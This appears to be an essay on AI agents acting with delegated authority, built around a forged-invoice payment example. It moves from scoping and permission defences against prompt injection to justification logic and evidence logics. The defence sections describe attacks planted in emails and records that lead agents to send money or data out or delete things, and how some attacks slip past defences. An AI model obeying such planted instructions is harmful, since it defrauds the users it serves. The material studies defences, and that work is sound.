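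*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent told to send a document by 10 a.m. for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. An agent that chose UPS because of recent problems with the Postal Service would probably be acting within its authority. One that spent $150 would not, and might have to pay the extra $50 itself. The price limit is easy to write as a formula (cost ≤ 100), but the judgement that reliability is worth another $20 is much harder to write down. A real shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An implied instruction to get a good price would normally rule that out, but that is less clear when bird flu has made eggs scarce.

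Kleinberger (2011) explains that under American law a computer program cannot be an agent, and that the penalties that discipline human agents don't affect software. This makes it more important to check an AI agent's understanding before it acts.

To capture the legal standard, a formula would need several things that m → p lacks:

- The amount, the account and the invoice number, and where each of these values may come from
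- Any special meanings that Ana gives to her words
- Her objective, from which to work out which other actions are necessary or incidental
- Every fact the agent has notice of that would change a reasonable person's reading
- A time, because the law judges the agent's understanding at the moment when it decides how to act

The values and special meanings are straightforward to add. The relevant facts are harder, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a reasonable person. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto suggests not trying to, and proposes a mandate with three parts: a goal in ordinary language, constraints that a computer can check, and written guidance for borderline cases. A program checks the constraints, and then a language model compares the action with the goal and the guidance. The model can stop an action that the program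 allowed, but it can't override the program's refusal.

Ana's constraints might be that the total is at most €2,000 and the account is the one in her supplier record. Her guidance might be to ask her when documents conflict. Paying €2,000 to the recorded account would pass the constraints, but the guidance should then stop it. This seems like the right division of labour, but Haryanto's paper is a proposal without an implementation, so it doesn't show how often the language model would decide correctly.

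### Declaring the scope in advance

Agents go beyond what users ask for often enough to matter, at least when someone is trying to make them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, cites a contest in which 13 frontier models each obeyed between 0.5% and 8.5% of the malicious instructions planted in their material, across 272,000 attacks. In another test it cites, six models obeyed between 13% and 43%. These figures don't include cases where an agent exceeds a request without being attacked, such as by overspending on eggs.

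In Muruaga's system, whoever starts a session declares the agent's task, the resources it may use, the types of action it may take and anything that is off limits. Software outside the model checks each proposed action against this declaration. The model can't change the declaration, so an email that persuades the model can't widen the agent's permissions. The system also forbids certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session.

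Muruaga's test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on how easily a model is fooled. It used 609 pairs of a task and an attack, with tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. The defence stopped every attack that sent data or money out; without it, these attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of work. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings.

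Eighteen attacks still succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task required. Ana has the same problem, because if she declares that her agent may make payments, a payment to a forged account is of the permitted type. Muruaga deliberately leaves it to other systems to check details such as the payee. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm got through, mostly because they needed only a single permitted type of action. As a partial safeguard, actions with a high enough impact need an approval tied to their exact details, so Ana might notice the unfamiliar account.

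A correct rule can also fail if someone mislabels an action. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that send data out had the label "write". The existing rules would have stopped these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly.

The system substantially reduces how much legitimate work the agent completes. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. The share of users' tasks it completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them, so even with approvals the agent completed about one-seventh fewer tasks.

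### Letting a model write the rules

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to translate the request into a list of permissions. The model receives only the user's authenticated request and trusted descriptions of the available tools, so a forged email can't influence it. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and specifies where each sensitive value must come from (the request, a trusted record or a particular field in another tool's output). An ordinary program then checks each action against the list. If the agent needs a permission that isn't there, a separate model decides whether the request justifies adding it.

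For Ana, the model might write:

- Tool: send payment
- Amount: the total on today's Acme invoice
- Account: the one in the supplier record
- Uses: 1

With this permission, the agent can't pay the new account even if the email fools it. But the model could just as sensibly have written "Account: the one on the invoice", since people normally look there. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user asks to pay the recipient named in a bill. Ana's invoice lists the new account, so under that version the program would approve the payment that the first version blocks. Her sentence doesn't determine which version is right. The list also has no obvious place for her condition. It could require the amount to equal the total on the order, but that is only part of what "matches" means.

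On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while task completion in the absence of attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. ToolFence seems to reduce task completion much less than Muruaga's system does, although the two studies used different models and Muruaga measured completion with attacks present.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributes, this time using Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench.

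| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| Full system | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| No checks on where values come from | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| No permissions added later | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |
| A model reviews every action | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |

Checking the values makes a large difference, which is a strong reason not to use a formula like p that includes neither an amount nor an account. Having a model review every action, with no written permissions, works almost as well as the full system but takes twice as long. Writing the request down therefore mostly saves time, at least on this benchmark, though it also gives an auditor a list to inspect.

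The version with no later permissions gives an indirect measure of how well a model translates requests. It completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence, so the original list must often have left out steps that the task needed. When Li and colleagues instead stopped the system from reusing approvals from earlier sessions, the reviewing model considered 1.8 requests per task, though some of these presumably came from attackers. The translator was GPT-4.1-mini, which is far behind the best current models, and a newer model would probably leave out less.

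It is harder to measure how often the translation permits too much. A missing permission shows up as an unfinished task, but an excessive one goes unnoticed unless an attack exploits it. In one test, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised actions and 227 legitimate ones. Permissions that named only a tool let through 254 of the unauthorised actions. Adding limits on the source of values, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 5, and the system still accepted every legitimate action. However, the stage and use limits account for most of the improvement, and the researchers had added out-of-order and repeated actions to the data specifically to test those two limits.

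Multi-step attacks are much harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. The attacker spreads instructions across several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. In legal terms, the attacker is forging implied authority. Any system that lets agents do what is "necessary or incidental" to a request has to decide what is necessary, usually by relying on documents that somebody else wrote.

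All five unauthorised actions that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request included the attacker's account number and described it as belonging to a "new landlord". ToolFence correctly traced the number to the user. If the email had fooled Ana instead of her agent, and she had typed the new account number into her request, even a perfect translation of that request into a formula would have allowed the agent to send €2,000 to the thief.

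## Writing the reasons down: justification logic

After such a payment, an auditor would want to trace the account number back to the email that fooled Ana, but m → p doesn't record that history. Justification logic can record it by replacing □F with t:F, which means "t is a reason for F". The reason t can contain smaller reasons, so a single expression can show how somebody reached a conclusion.

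The notation comes from mathematics, where the reasons are proofs. In 1933 Kurt Gödel proposed reading □F as "F is provable", with □F → F as one of the laws. This reading fails if "provable" means provable in a particular system of arithmetic. The law implies that the system never proves a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system can't prove that about itself. In a 1938 lecture Gödel suggested talking about specific proofs instead. The system can check that any given proof doesn't end in a contradiction, though it can't prove this for all proofs at once. The lecture went unpublished for decades, and Sergei Artemov rediscovered the idea independently in the early 1990s (Fitting, 2018, *What Are Justification Logics?*). Artemov called the result the Logic of Proofs, or LP. Logicians later extended the notation to other kinds of evidence, such as documents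 and observations.

### How reasons combine

The t in t:F is a justification term. The simplest terms are variables, which stand for unanalysed reasons such as a document, and constants, which stand for reasons to accept laws of logic. If s and t are terms, so are s·t, s + t and !t. Since t:F is a formula, one reason can be about another, as in s:(t:F).

LP adds these axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

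- Application: s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G)
- Sum: s:F → [s + t]:F, and t:F → [s + t]:F
- Factivity: t:F → F
- Checker: t:F → !t:(t:F)

The basic justification logic, J, has only application and sum. J with factivity is JT, and J with the checker is J4.

Application is closure under consequence with the reasons recorded. If s is a reason for "if F then G" and t is a reason for F, then s applied to t is a reason for G. Sum combines two reasons into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia, where if one volume is enough to establish F, so is the set.

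Factivity suits proofs, because whatever has a proof is true, but a forged invoice can be a reason to believe in a debt that doesn't exist. Factivity also rules out conflicting reasons. If b, the supplier record, is a reason to believe that Acme hasn't changed its account, and e, the email, is a reason to believe that it has, factivity makes both claims true, which is impossible. Ana's records should therefore use J. Her company could still adopt t:p → p for particular terms that it has decided to act on.

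The checker term !t is a reason to believe that t is a reason for F. The encyclopedia's examples are a referee's report on a proof and the output of a program that verifies proofs. The payment service could issue something similar after it checks the agent's reasoning. But the checker axiom is doubtful as a general law about evidence. The email might be some reason to believe that the account has changed even if nobody has a reason to believe that the email is such a reason.

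An auditor might also want a certificate that t is *not* a reason for F. Some logics have an operation, written ?t, that produces one. This operation can't exist for mathematical proofs, because ?t would have to be a single proof covering each of the infinitely many statements that t doesn't prove.

### The invoice as a term

Let i be the content of the invoice and o the content of the order. The variable x stands for the invoice, y for the order, k for the company's rule for comparing them, and r for Ana's instruction, including the policy that gives it effect. As before, m means that the invoice matches and p that its payment is approved.

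1. k:(i → (o → m)), a premise
2. x:i, a premise
3. [k·x]:(o → m), from lines 1 and 2 by application
4. y:o, a premise
5. [(k·x)·y]:m, from lines 3 and 4 by application
6. r:(m → p), a premise
7. [r·((k·x)·y)]:p, from lines 6 and 5 by application

The last term lists every source the derivation used, and its brackets show how the agent combined them. The agent applied the comparison rule to the invoice, then to the order, and then applied Ana's instruction to the result.

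The agent that never opened the order has a different term. Let z be the file of Acme's earlier invoices, which supports q, "the earlier invoices all matched", and let j be that agent's reason for accepting q → m. Its term is [r·(j·z)]:p. If some of the earlier invoices turn out to be wrong, an auditor can search for payments whose terms contain z and leave the others alone.

The auditor can also open up r. In the access-control calculus, m → p followed from Ana's message and the policy that she controls such statements. Let u be her signed message and v the policy:

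- u:(Ana says (m → p))
- v:((Ana says (m → p)) → (m → p))
- [v·u]:(m → p), by application

Replacing r with v·u gives [(v·u)·((k·x)·y)]:p, which records who asked as well as what evidence the agent had. The same method could add the certificate for Ana's key.

A term covers only what its formula mentions, and p doesn't name an account, so no part of this term concerns one. If p were "payment of €2,000 to the new account is approved", the derivation would need a premise about that account, and the term would include the source of that premise (the email, or Ana's own message).

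The sum axiom makes the record less trustworthy. The agent that relied on earlier invoices can use it to derive [(r·(j·z)) + y]:p, which mentions the order even though the agent never opened it. A careful auditor will notice that only a plus sign connects y to the rest, but a program that just lists the letters in each term will miss this. Some justification logics omit sum, which seems wise for audit records.

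### Reasons for the laws of logic

Suppose the invoice and the order arrive in one file, w, so that the premise is w:(i ∧ o). To get a reason for i alone, the agent needs a reason for the logical law (i ∧ o) → i. Constants supply the reasons for such laws. If a:((i ∧ o) → i), then [a·w]:i.

A constant specification is the list of axioms for which a logic supplies constants. Formally, it is a set of formulas of the form eₙ:…:e₁:A, where A is an axiom and each e is a constant. If it contains such a formula, it also contains the shorter ones inside it, down to e₁:A. An empty list describes an agent that takes no law of logic to be justified. That agent can't prove any formula t:F without premises, but it can still derive the invoice term, because every step of that derivation started from a premise. The total specification lets every constant justify every axiom, so a constant in a term doesn't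 show which law the agent used. In *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, Pandžić (2022) instead requires each constant to justify at most one formula, which is better for an audit.

A specification is axiomatically appropriate if every axiom has a constant and every formula already on the list has one too. With such a specification, J has the internalisation property, which means that if F is a theorem, there is a term t such that t:F is also a theorem. The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation of F. Modus ponens (from G → F and G, infer F) is the only rule of inference, so the proof has three cases.

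1. F is an axiom. The specification then contains c:F for some constant c.
2. F is on the list itself, as eₙ:…:e₁:A. The specification then also contains eₙ₊₁:F for some further constant.
3. F follows from G → F and G by modus ponens. Both have shorter derivations, so by the induction hypothesis there are terms s and t for which s:(G → F) and t:G are theorems. By application, [s·t]:F is a theorem.

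Writing a constant for each axiom in a theorem's proof and a dot for each use of modus ponens produces a term for the theorem. The lifting lemma does the same for derivations from premises. If F follows from B₁, …, Bₙ, then t:F follows from x₁:B₁, …, xₙ:Bₙ, for some term t built in the same way from those variables and constants. The agent can therefore reason with plain formulas and leave a program to write the term, as long as the agent keeps a record of each step.

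### When t counts as a reason for F

Melvin Fitting's semantics adds evidence to the possible worlds of belief logic. A model has a set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from each (the ones the agent thinks possible there), and an assignment of truth values. It also has an evidence function E, where E(t, F) is the set of worlds at which t is admissible evidence for F. "Admissible" has roughly its courtroom meaning: the jury may consider the evidence but needn't accept it. The formula t:F holds at a world if

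- F is true in every world accessible from there, and
- t is admissible evidence for F there.

The evidence function must respect the operations on terms. Wherever s is admissible for F → G and t is admissible for F, s·t must be admissible for G. Wherever s or t is admissible for F, s + t must be too. Each constant must be admissible everywhere for the axioms the specification assigns to it.

We can model the invoice example with two worlds. In the first, Acme still uses the recorded account. In the second, it has moved to the new one, so c ("Acme now banks at the new account") is true only there. The statements i, o and m are true in both. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so both worlds are accessible from each. Let n be the delivery note and d the statement "40 chairs arrived". In both worlds, x is admissible for i, y for o, k for i → (o → m), e for c, and n for ¬d. Nothing else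 is admissible unless the conditions above require it.

| Formula | True in every accessible world? | Admissible evidence? | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [(k·x)·y]:m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| e:c | No | Yes | No |
| n:m | Yes | No | No |

The last two formulas fail for different reasons. The agent has evidence that the account has changed but doesn't believe that it has. The agent believes the invoice matches, but the delivery note isn't evidence for that.

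Giordani (2015), in *A new framework for justification logic*, points out a problem with this semantics. t:F holds whenever the agent believes F and t is admissible for F, even if the agent has never thought about t. Suppose the agent in the model never opened the order and believes m only because Acme's earlier invoices matched. The formula [(k·x)·y]:m still holds, because m is true in both worlds and the documents are admissible. The two agents had different terms in their records, but the model assigns both the better reason unless its builder leaves out evidence that the agent didn't use.

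Giordani's solution is to separate the objective support that evidence gives a statement, whether or not anyone has noticed it, from an agent's acceptance of something as support, which may be mistaken. An auditor needs both relations, since a payment can go wrong because the evidence was bad or because the agent ignored good evidence.

### Red barns and signed invoices

The best-known argument for tracking reasons is an example from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. You are driving through an area full of papier-mâché barns, though you don't know this, and you happen to look at a real one. You believe it's a barn, but most people would say you don't know it, because you could easily have been looking at a fake. But if the barn in front of you is red and none of the fakes are, you know it's a red barn, because no fake looks like that.

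Let B be "it's a barn" and R "it's red". In ordinary belief logic the facts are:

- □B, which is belief but not knowledge
- □(B ∧ R), which is knowledge
- □((B ∧ R) → B), which is knowledge of a logical law

□B follows from the second and third lines by closure, so it should be knowledge. But the first line is also □B, and it isn't knowledge. Either closure fails or the same formula both is and isn't knowledge.

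In justification logic, let u be your reason for believing B from the barn's general appearance and v your reason for B ∧ R, and let a be the constant for the logical law. Then:

- u:B
- v:(B ∧ R)
- a:((B ∧ R) → B)
- [a·v]:B, by application

You know that it's a barn for reason a·v but only believe it for reason u. Closure still holds, because it applies only to a·v.

Payments raise the same issue. If forgers are sending out invoices with Acme's logo but can't forge its digital signature, an agent that relied on the logo has a poor reason to think an invoice is Acme's, even when it is. An agent that checked the signature knows that the invoice is a signed Acme invoice, and therefore that it is an Acme invoice. However, we know that v is a better reason than u from the story about the barns. In the logic, u:B and [a·v]:B are both true, and neither formula shows how good its reason is.

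Terms can also distinguish between logically equivalent sentences, which makes the logic hyperintensional. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable and so equivalent, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, a check that 40 times 50 is 2,000 doesn't verify the sums on another invoice, even if those sums are also correct. Someone who has a proof that two statements are equivalent can combine it with a reason for one to get a reason for the other, and the combined term will show that they used the proof.

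### Putting terms in place of boxes

If you replace every term in a theorem of J with a box, you get a theorem of K, the basic modal logic. The application axiom, for example, becomes closure under consequence. Conversely, the realisation theorem shows that an algorithm can replace the boxes in any theorem of K with terms to produce a theorem of J. The same correspondence holds between LP and S4, the modal logic Gödel used for provability.

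Fitting gives an example from S4. With the invoice's letters, it is the theorem (□i ∨ □o) → □(□i ∨ □o): an agent that believes i or believes o also believes that it does one or the other. It becomes

(x:i ∨ y:o) → [a·!x + b′·!y]:(x:i ∨ y:o)

Here a and b′ are constants for the two laws that a statement implies any disjunction ("or" statement) that contains it. If x:i holds, then !x is a reason for x:i, and a·!x is a reason for the whole disjunction. If y:o holds, b′·!y is a reason for the same disjunction. The proof has to cover both cases with one term, so LP needs sum. The boxes on the left have become variables, and the box on the right has become a term computed from them, so Fitting describes the theorem as having a kind of input and output.

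Infinitely many modal logics have counterparts of this kind, although Löb's principle, a law about provability, resists a fully explicit version. For these logics, switching from boxes to terms loses no valid principles of reasoning. But realisation applies to theorems, not to case histories. If a log contains only □m, no algorithm can recover whether the agent read the order or guessed from earlier invoices. Even a theorem can be realised with different terms.

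The switch can make the logic computationally easier. Under standard conditions on the constants, deciding whether a formula is a theorem of J, JT, J4 or LP is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "for every short X, is there a short Y that passes a quick test?" The same problem for the corresponding modal logics is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder. The payment service's task is much simpler if the agent sends the whole derivation, because the service then only has to check one application for each dot.

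### How much must the agent notice?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that agents have drawn every consequence of their beliefs. It is hard to remove without making agents unable to draw even simple inferences. As Artemov and Kuznets (2014) explain in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, any long inference consists of short steps, so an agent that can take every short step can in principle take them all. Many logicians have tried to block this with a filter, such as a list of the statements the agent is aware of. But with an unrestricted filter, an agent can know "A and B" without knowing either A or B, if neither is on the list.

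Artemov and Kuznets propose measuring the effort instead. The rules of tic-tac-toe and chess both determine a best strategy, but people can only work out the one for tic-tac-toe. Their earlier paper, *Logical omniscience as a computational complexity problem*, turns this into a test. An agent is *not* logically omniscient if, whenever the system proves a claim that the agent knows F, a computer can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of that claim. By this test, agents in the main modal logics are logically omniscient, given common assumptions in complexity theory. The formula □F is only one symbol longer than F, so the claim can be short even when the proof of F is enormous. Agents in justification logic are not logically omniscient with respect to claims of the form t:F, because t has to grow with the reasoning that it records.

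This is an improvement for an auditor, who can see how much work a conclusion took, but the agent is as idealised as before. Application is still an axiom, so an agent that has the order, the invoice and the comparison rule already has (k·x)·y as a reason for m, even if it hasn't compared the two documents. In Giordani's more realistic version, an agent that accepts the separate reasons *can come to* accept the combined one by taking further steps. This version correctly describes an agent that has both documents open and pays without comparing them.

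### Adding the delivery note

Let t be the term that the agent derived, r·((k·x)·y), so that t:p. Now the agent reads the delivery note, n, which lists 38 chairs. By the sum axiom, t:p implies

[t + n]:p

The agent then reads the email, and the same axiom gives [(t + n) + e]:p. The agent's reasons still justify p, whatever it adds to them.

This is the basic logic's main failure as a tool for judging whether an action was warranted. Pandžić traces it to the logic's origin in mathematics, where a new theorem never cancels an old proof. Adding a second volume to an encyclopedia is equally harmless only if the new volume doesn't correct the first.

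Dropping the sum axiom isn't enough to fix this. Without it the agent can't derive [t + n]:p, but it can still derive t:p from the same premises, because J is built on classical logic and is therefore monotonic. Adding the premise n:¬d doesn't remove any of the others, so somebody has to decide that the delivery note matters and withdraw one of them by hand.

Direct conflict is even more awkward. The supplier record supports ¬c and the email supports c. Logicians treat ¬c as short for c → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. So:

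1. b:(c → ⊥), from the supplier record
2. e:c, from the email
3. [b·e]:⊥, from lines 1 and 2 by application
4. a:(⊥ → F), where a is now the constant for the law that anything follows from a contradiction
5. [a·(b·e)]:F, from lines 4 and 3 by application

F can be any statement, including the approval of a payment to the thief. The access-control logics had a similar problem when Ana contradicted herself. The damage is smaller here because J has no factivity axiom, so F itself doesn't follow. The term also shows that the "reason" comes from combining two sources that disagree. A payment service could refuse any such term, but the company would have to add that rule because it isn't part of the logic. Another option is an axiom that nothing justifies a contradiction, ¬(t:⊥), but then the record can't contain both b:¬c and e:c, and Ana would want it to show that conflict.

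The model with two worlds seems to handle the conflict better. There the email is admissible evidence for c, and we could make the supplier record admissible evidence for ¬c, yet the agent believes neither. That is sensible, but it comes from the decision to put both worlds in the model rather than from the logic.

Several extensions deal with defeat directly. Pandžić adds default reasons, which hold only until another reason defeats them. *Toward learning and reasoning in first-order justification logic* (2025), also by Pandžić, extends this approach to a language for describing individual objects and their properties. It includes a rule's exceptions in the formulas themselves, so the rules don't need a separate ranking. In *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI*, Pandžić and Graff attach numerical weights to terms.

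Other recent work does not address defeat. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (Marin, Padhiar and Shillito, 2026) develops models for a constructive justification logic with a second kind of term, which can record that a statement is possible. An earlier paper, *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)* (Marin and Padhiar, 2025), gives an algorithm for translating modal theorems into this language. Ana's agent could use this language to note that Acme may have changed its account. But both papers keep the sum axioms, so the note would not affect the payment.

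### What makes something a reason

The axioms determine how reasons combine but not which reasons an agent can start from. An agent can write f:m, where f is this morning's weather forecast, without violating any axiom, and then derive [r·f]:p.

Defenders of the logic reply that this is deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification logic "does not directly analyze" what it means for t to justify F, just as Boolean logic doesn't analyse "or" beyond giving its axioms and truth table. The reply is fair, because a logic isn't expected to include facts about invoices, and leaving them out allows the same rules to cover proofs, signatures and eyewitnesses. But an auditor still has to find out by other means whether x was good evidence.

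For mathematical proofs, the term itself can show whether it justifies a statement. *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (Ghilezan and Padhiar, 2026) uses terms from the lambda calculus, a formal model of computation in which a program of a given type is also a proof of a corresponding statement. The logic has no sum operation and needs no constants. But it would be a poor way to record evidence, because one of its theorems is A → [x]A, where [x]A is the paper's notation for x:A and x is any variable. If the invoice does match, then every variable counts as a reason to think so, even one that stands for something unrelated, such as a weather forecast.

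Another approach is to grade the reasons. Kokkinis (2019), in *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics*, describes someone who learns the same fact from a reliable newspaper, s, and an unreliable neighbour, t. The formulas P≥0.8(s:F) and P≥0.2(t:F) put the probability that the source justifies the claim at 0.8 or more for the newspaper and 0.2 or more for the neighbour. These probabilities describe the link between source and claim, which is where Ana's doubts about the email belong, but they also need a basis.

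In practice, the company would have to list which documents count as evidence for which statements. Some entries are easy, since an order is evidence of what Ana ordered and a weather forecast isn't evidence of anything about Acme. The email is harder. If the list excludes it, the agent will ignore a genuine change of account. Including it gives the agent evidence on both sides, and justification logic has no rule for what the agent should then believe.

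## Forming beliefs from conflicting evidence

When the supplier record and the email conflict over Acme's account, justification logic combines them into a reason for a contradiction. *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) instead represents each piece of evidence by the set of possible worlds it leaves open, and the agent believes only what holds on every consistent way of combining the pieces. This loses the step-by-step record that a justification term provides, but it gives the agent a rule for what to believe when its documents conflict.

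### Evidence as sets of worlds

An evidence model consists of a set of worlds, a family of subsets of those worlds (the pieces of evidence), and a specification of which basic statements are true at each world. A piece of evidence can't be empty, because a document that ruled out every world would contradict itself. The set of all worlds always belongs to the family, though it rules nothing out. Evidence can be false, meaning that it doesn't contain the actual world. Two pieces conflict if they have no world in common.

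The agent has evidence *for* a statement if the statement is true throughout at least one piece of evidence. This is a weak condition. As van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018) explain in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, an agent can have evidence for each of two statements without having evidence for their conjunction. Ana's agent has evidence that the account has changed and evidence that it hasn't, without contradiction.

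An agent's beliefs depend on all its evidence. A collection of pieces of evidence is consistent if the pieces in every finite selection from it have a world in common. It is maximal if adding any other available piece would make it inconsistent. The agent believes a statement if every maximal consistent collection supports it.

The invoice case has the same four worlds as before:

| World | Acme's account | Delivery |
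|---|---|---|
| w1 | Changed | Full |
| w2 | Changed | Two chairs short |
| w3 | Unchanged | Full |
| w4 | Unchanged | Two chairs short |

The email is {w1, w2}, the supplier record is {w3, w4} and the delivery note is {w2, w4}. The agent's beliefs follow in four steps:

1. The email and the supplier record have no world in common, so no consistent collection contains both.
2. The email and the delivery note together leave only w2.
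3. The supplier record and the delivery note together leave only w4.
4. The delivery is short in both w2 and w4, so the agent believes that it was short. The account has changed in w2 but not in w4, so the agent has no belief about the account.

This result seems right for the account. But the agent's belief about the chairs depends on no other evidence contradicting the delivery note. Acme's invoice is for 40 chairs, and if we treat it as evidence that 40 chairs arrived, we add the set {w1, w3}. There are then four maximal collections, each leaving a different world, and the agent has no belief about either question. The modeler has to decide whether an invoice is evidence of delivery.

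### Open and dense sets

Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, define belief using ideas from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and continuity without measuring distances. They build up to it in stages:

- *Combined evidence* is what a finite number of pieces have in common, provided that they have something in common. The email and the delivery note combine to give {w2}.
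- An *argument* is one piece of combined evidence, or several joined with "or". In topology these are the non-empty *open* sets.
- A *justification* is an argument that overlaps with every piece of combined evidence, so that nothing the agent has contradicts it. Such a set is *dense*.

The agent believes a statement if the worlds where it is true include a dense open set. In the invoice case, both {w2} and {w4} are combined evidence, so a dense set must contain both worlds. The smallest dense open set is {w2, w4}, which is the evidence from the delivery note.

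| Statement | Worlds | Best argument for it | What contradicts the argument? | Does the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery was short | w2, w4 | The delivery note | Nothing | Yes |
| The delivery was full | w1, w3 | None | – | No |
| The account has changed | w1, w2 | The email | The supplier record | No |
| The account is unchanged | w3, w4 | The supplier record | The email | No |

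*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) describes density as a kind of debate. Each piece of combined evidence is a possible objection, and a statement is justified if its defender can answer every objection with evidence that supports the statement and is consistent with the objection. The defender of "the delivery was short" can use the delivery note to answer an objection based on the email or the supplier record, but the defender of "the account has changed" has no answer to the supplier record.

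### When the two rules disagree

The two rules always agree when there are finitely many pieces of evidence. The simplest example in Baltag and colleagues' paper where they disagree uses the natural numbers, which we can picture as delivery days. Suppose Acme sends a notice every day forever, and the nth notice states that the chairs will arrive on day n or later. Suppose also that the chairs will eventually arrive.

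Any finite number of these notices are consistent, so the whole series counts as one maximal collection. But no day fits all of them. Under van Benthem and Pacuit's rule, the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that the series leaves open. Since there are none, it believes everything, including contradictions. Under the topological rule, it believes, for each n, that the chairs will arrive on day n or later, but it never believes a contradiction. Its beliefs are still peculiar, because any finite number of them can be true together but all of them can't.

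If we add a world in which the chairs never arrive, it is the only world that fits every notice, so under the older rule the agent concludes that they will never arrive. Under the topological rule it doesn't, because after any finite set of notices the chairs could still arrive on a later day. The older conclusion would be defensible if the agent had read infinitely many notices, but no agent will ever do that.

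Baltag and colleagues consider inconsistent belief "a bug, not a feature" for an ideally rational agent. They also prove that their logics are decidable, so a computer can always determine whether a formula is valid. Neither repair affects Ana, who has only three documents. It is more useful to an auditor that each belief now comes with a justification they can inspect.

### Knowledge and misleading documents

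Baltag and colleagues define knowledge as correctly justified belief. The agent knows a statement if one of its justifications for the statement contains the actual world. If 38 chairs did arrive, the delivery note is true and the agent knows that the delivery was short.

This is stronger than having a justified belief that happens to be true. Suppose the delivery note means that somebody counted the chairs and found 38, and suppose there is a fifth world, w5, where the account is unchanged and the delivery was short but the clerk only guessed the number. The note doesn't contain w5. If w5 is the actual world, the agent still correctly believes that the delivery was short, but it doesn't know this, because no argument for a short delivery contains w5.

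However, the definition can be too broad. In world w1 of the four-world example, the account has changed and all 40 chairs arrived. The agent believes "the account has changed or the delivery was short" because of the delivery note, which is false. The email is true, but the agent doesn't rely on it because the supplier record contradicts it. The definition still counts the belief as knowledge, because the argument "email or delivery note" is dense and contains w1. An auditor would want to know which document the agent relied on, but joining the two sets hides this.

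Knowledge of this kind can also disappear when the agent learns something true. In an example from the philosopher Peter Klein, Loretta works out correctly that she owes $500 in tax and asks her accountant to check. He finds no errors and writes back, but he accidentally leaves out the word "no", so his letter reads "Your return contains errors". If Loretta reads the letter, she will stop believing that she owes $500. The model has three worlds:

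- x1, the actual world, where she owes $500 and the accountant's letter is wrong
- x2, where she owes $500 and the letter is right
- x3, where she owes some other amount and the letter is right

Her calculations are {x1, x2} and her trust in the accountant is {x2, x3}. These overlap, so her calculations are a justification, and since they contain x1, she knows what she owes. The letter rules out x2, because a correct letter reporting errors doesn't fit with her owing $500, so it adds {x1, x3}. Combining this with her trust in the accountant leaves {x3}, which contradicts her calculations.

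Something similar could happen to Ana's agent. Suppose the account is unchanged and 38 chairs arrived (w4), so the agent knows the delivery was short. A colleague then truthfully reports that every supplier that changed its account this year delivered in full. This report rules out only w2, but combined with the forged email it leaves {w1}, which contradicts the delivery note. The agent therefore loses its true belief that chairs are missing, even though the forged email was only about the bank account.

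Baltag and colleagues call new evidence misleading if combining it with old evidence produces something new and false. They prove that an agent knows a statement exactly when it has an argument for it that no non-misleading evidence can defeat. The same argument must survive all such evidence, because an agent that keeps finding new reasons for an old belief may never have had a good one. The definition is sensible, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to pay, because it would need to know which world is actual to tell which evidence is misleading. Warrant therefore depends on whether the agent had a justification, even if that justification was incorrect.

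### Adding and withdrawing evidence

Adding the colleague's report as evidence removed a belief, which is impossible in the basic justification logic. Adding a document means adding its set to the family and recomputing the combined evidence. The document doesn't have to be true or consistent with the others.

Withdrawing a document means removing its set. Suppose the agent discovers that the email came from an address Acme has never used, so it withdraws the email. The supplier record and the delivery note together leave only w4, so the agent now believes that the account is unchanged and the delivery was short. Adding a conflicting set corresponds closely to a rebutting defeater, and removing a set to an undercutting defeater.

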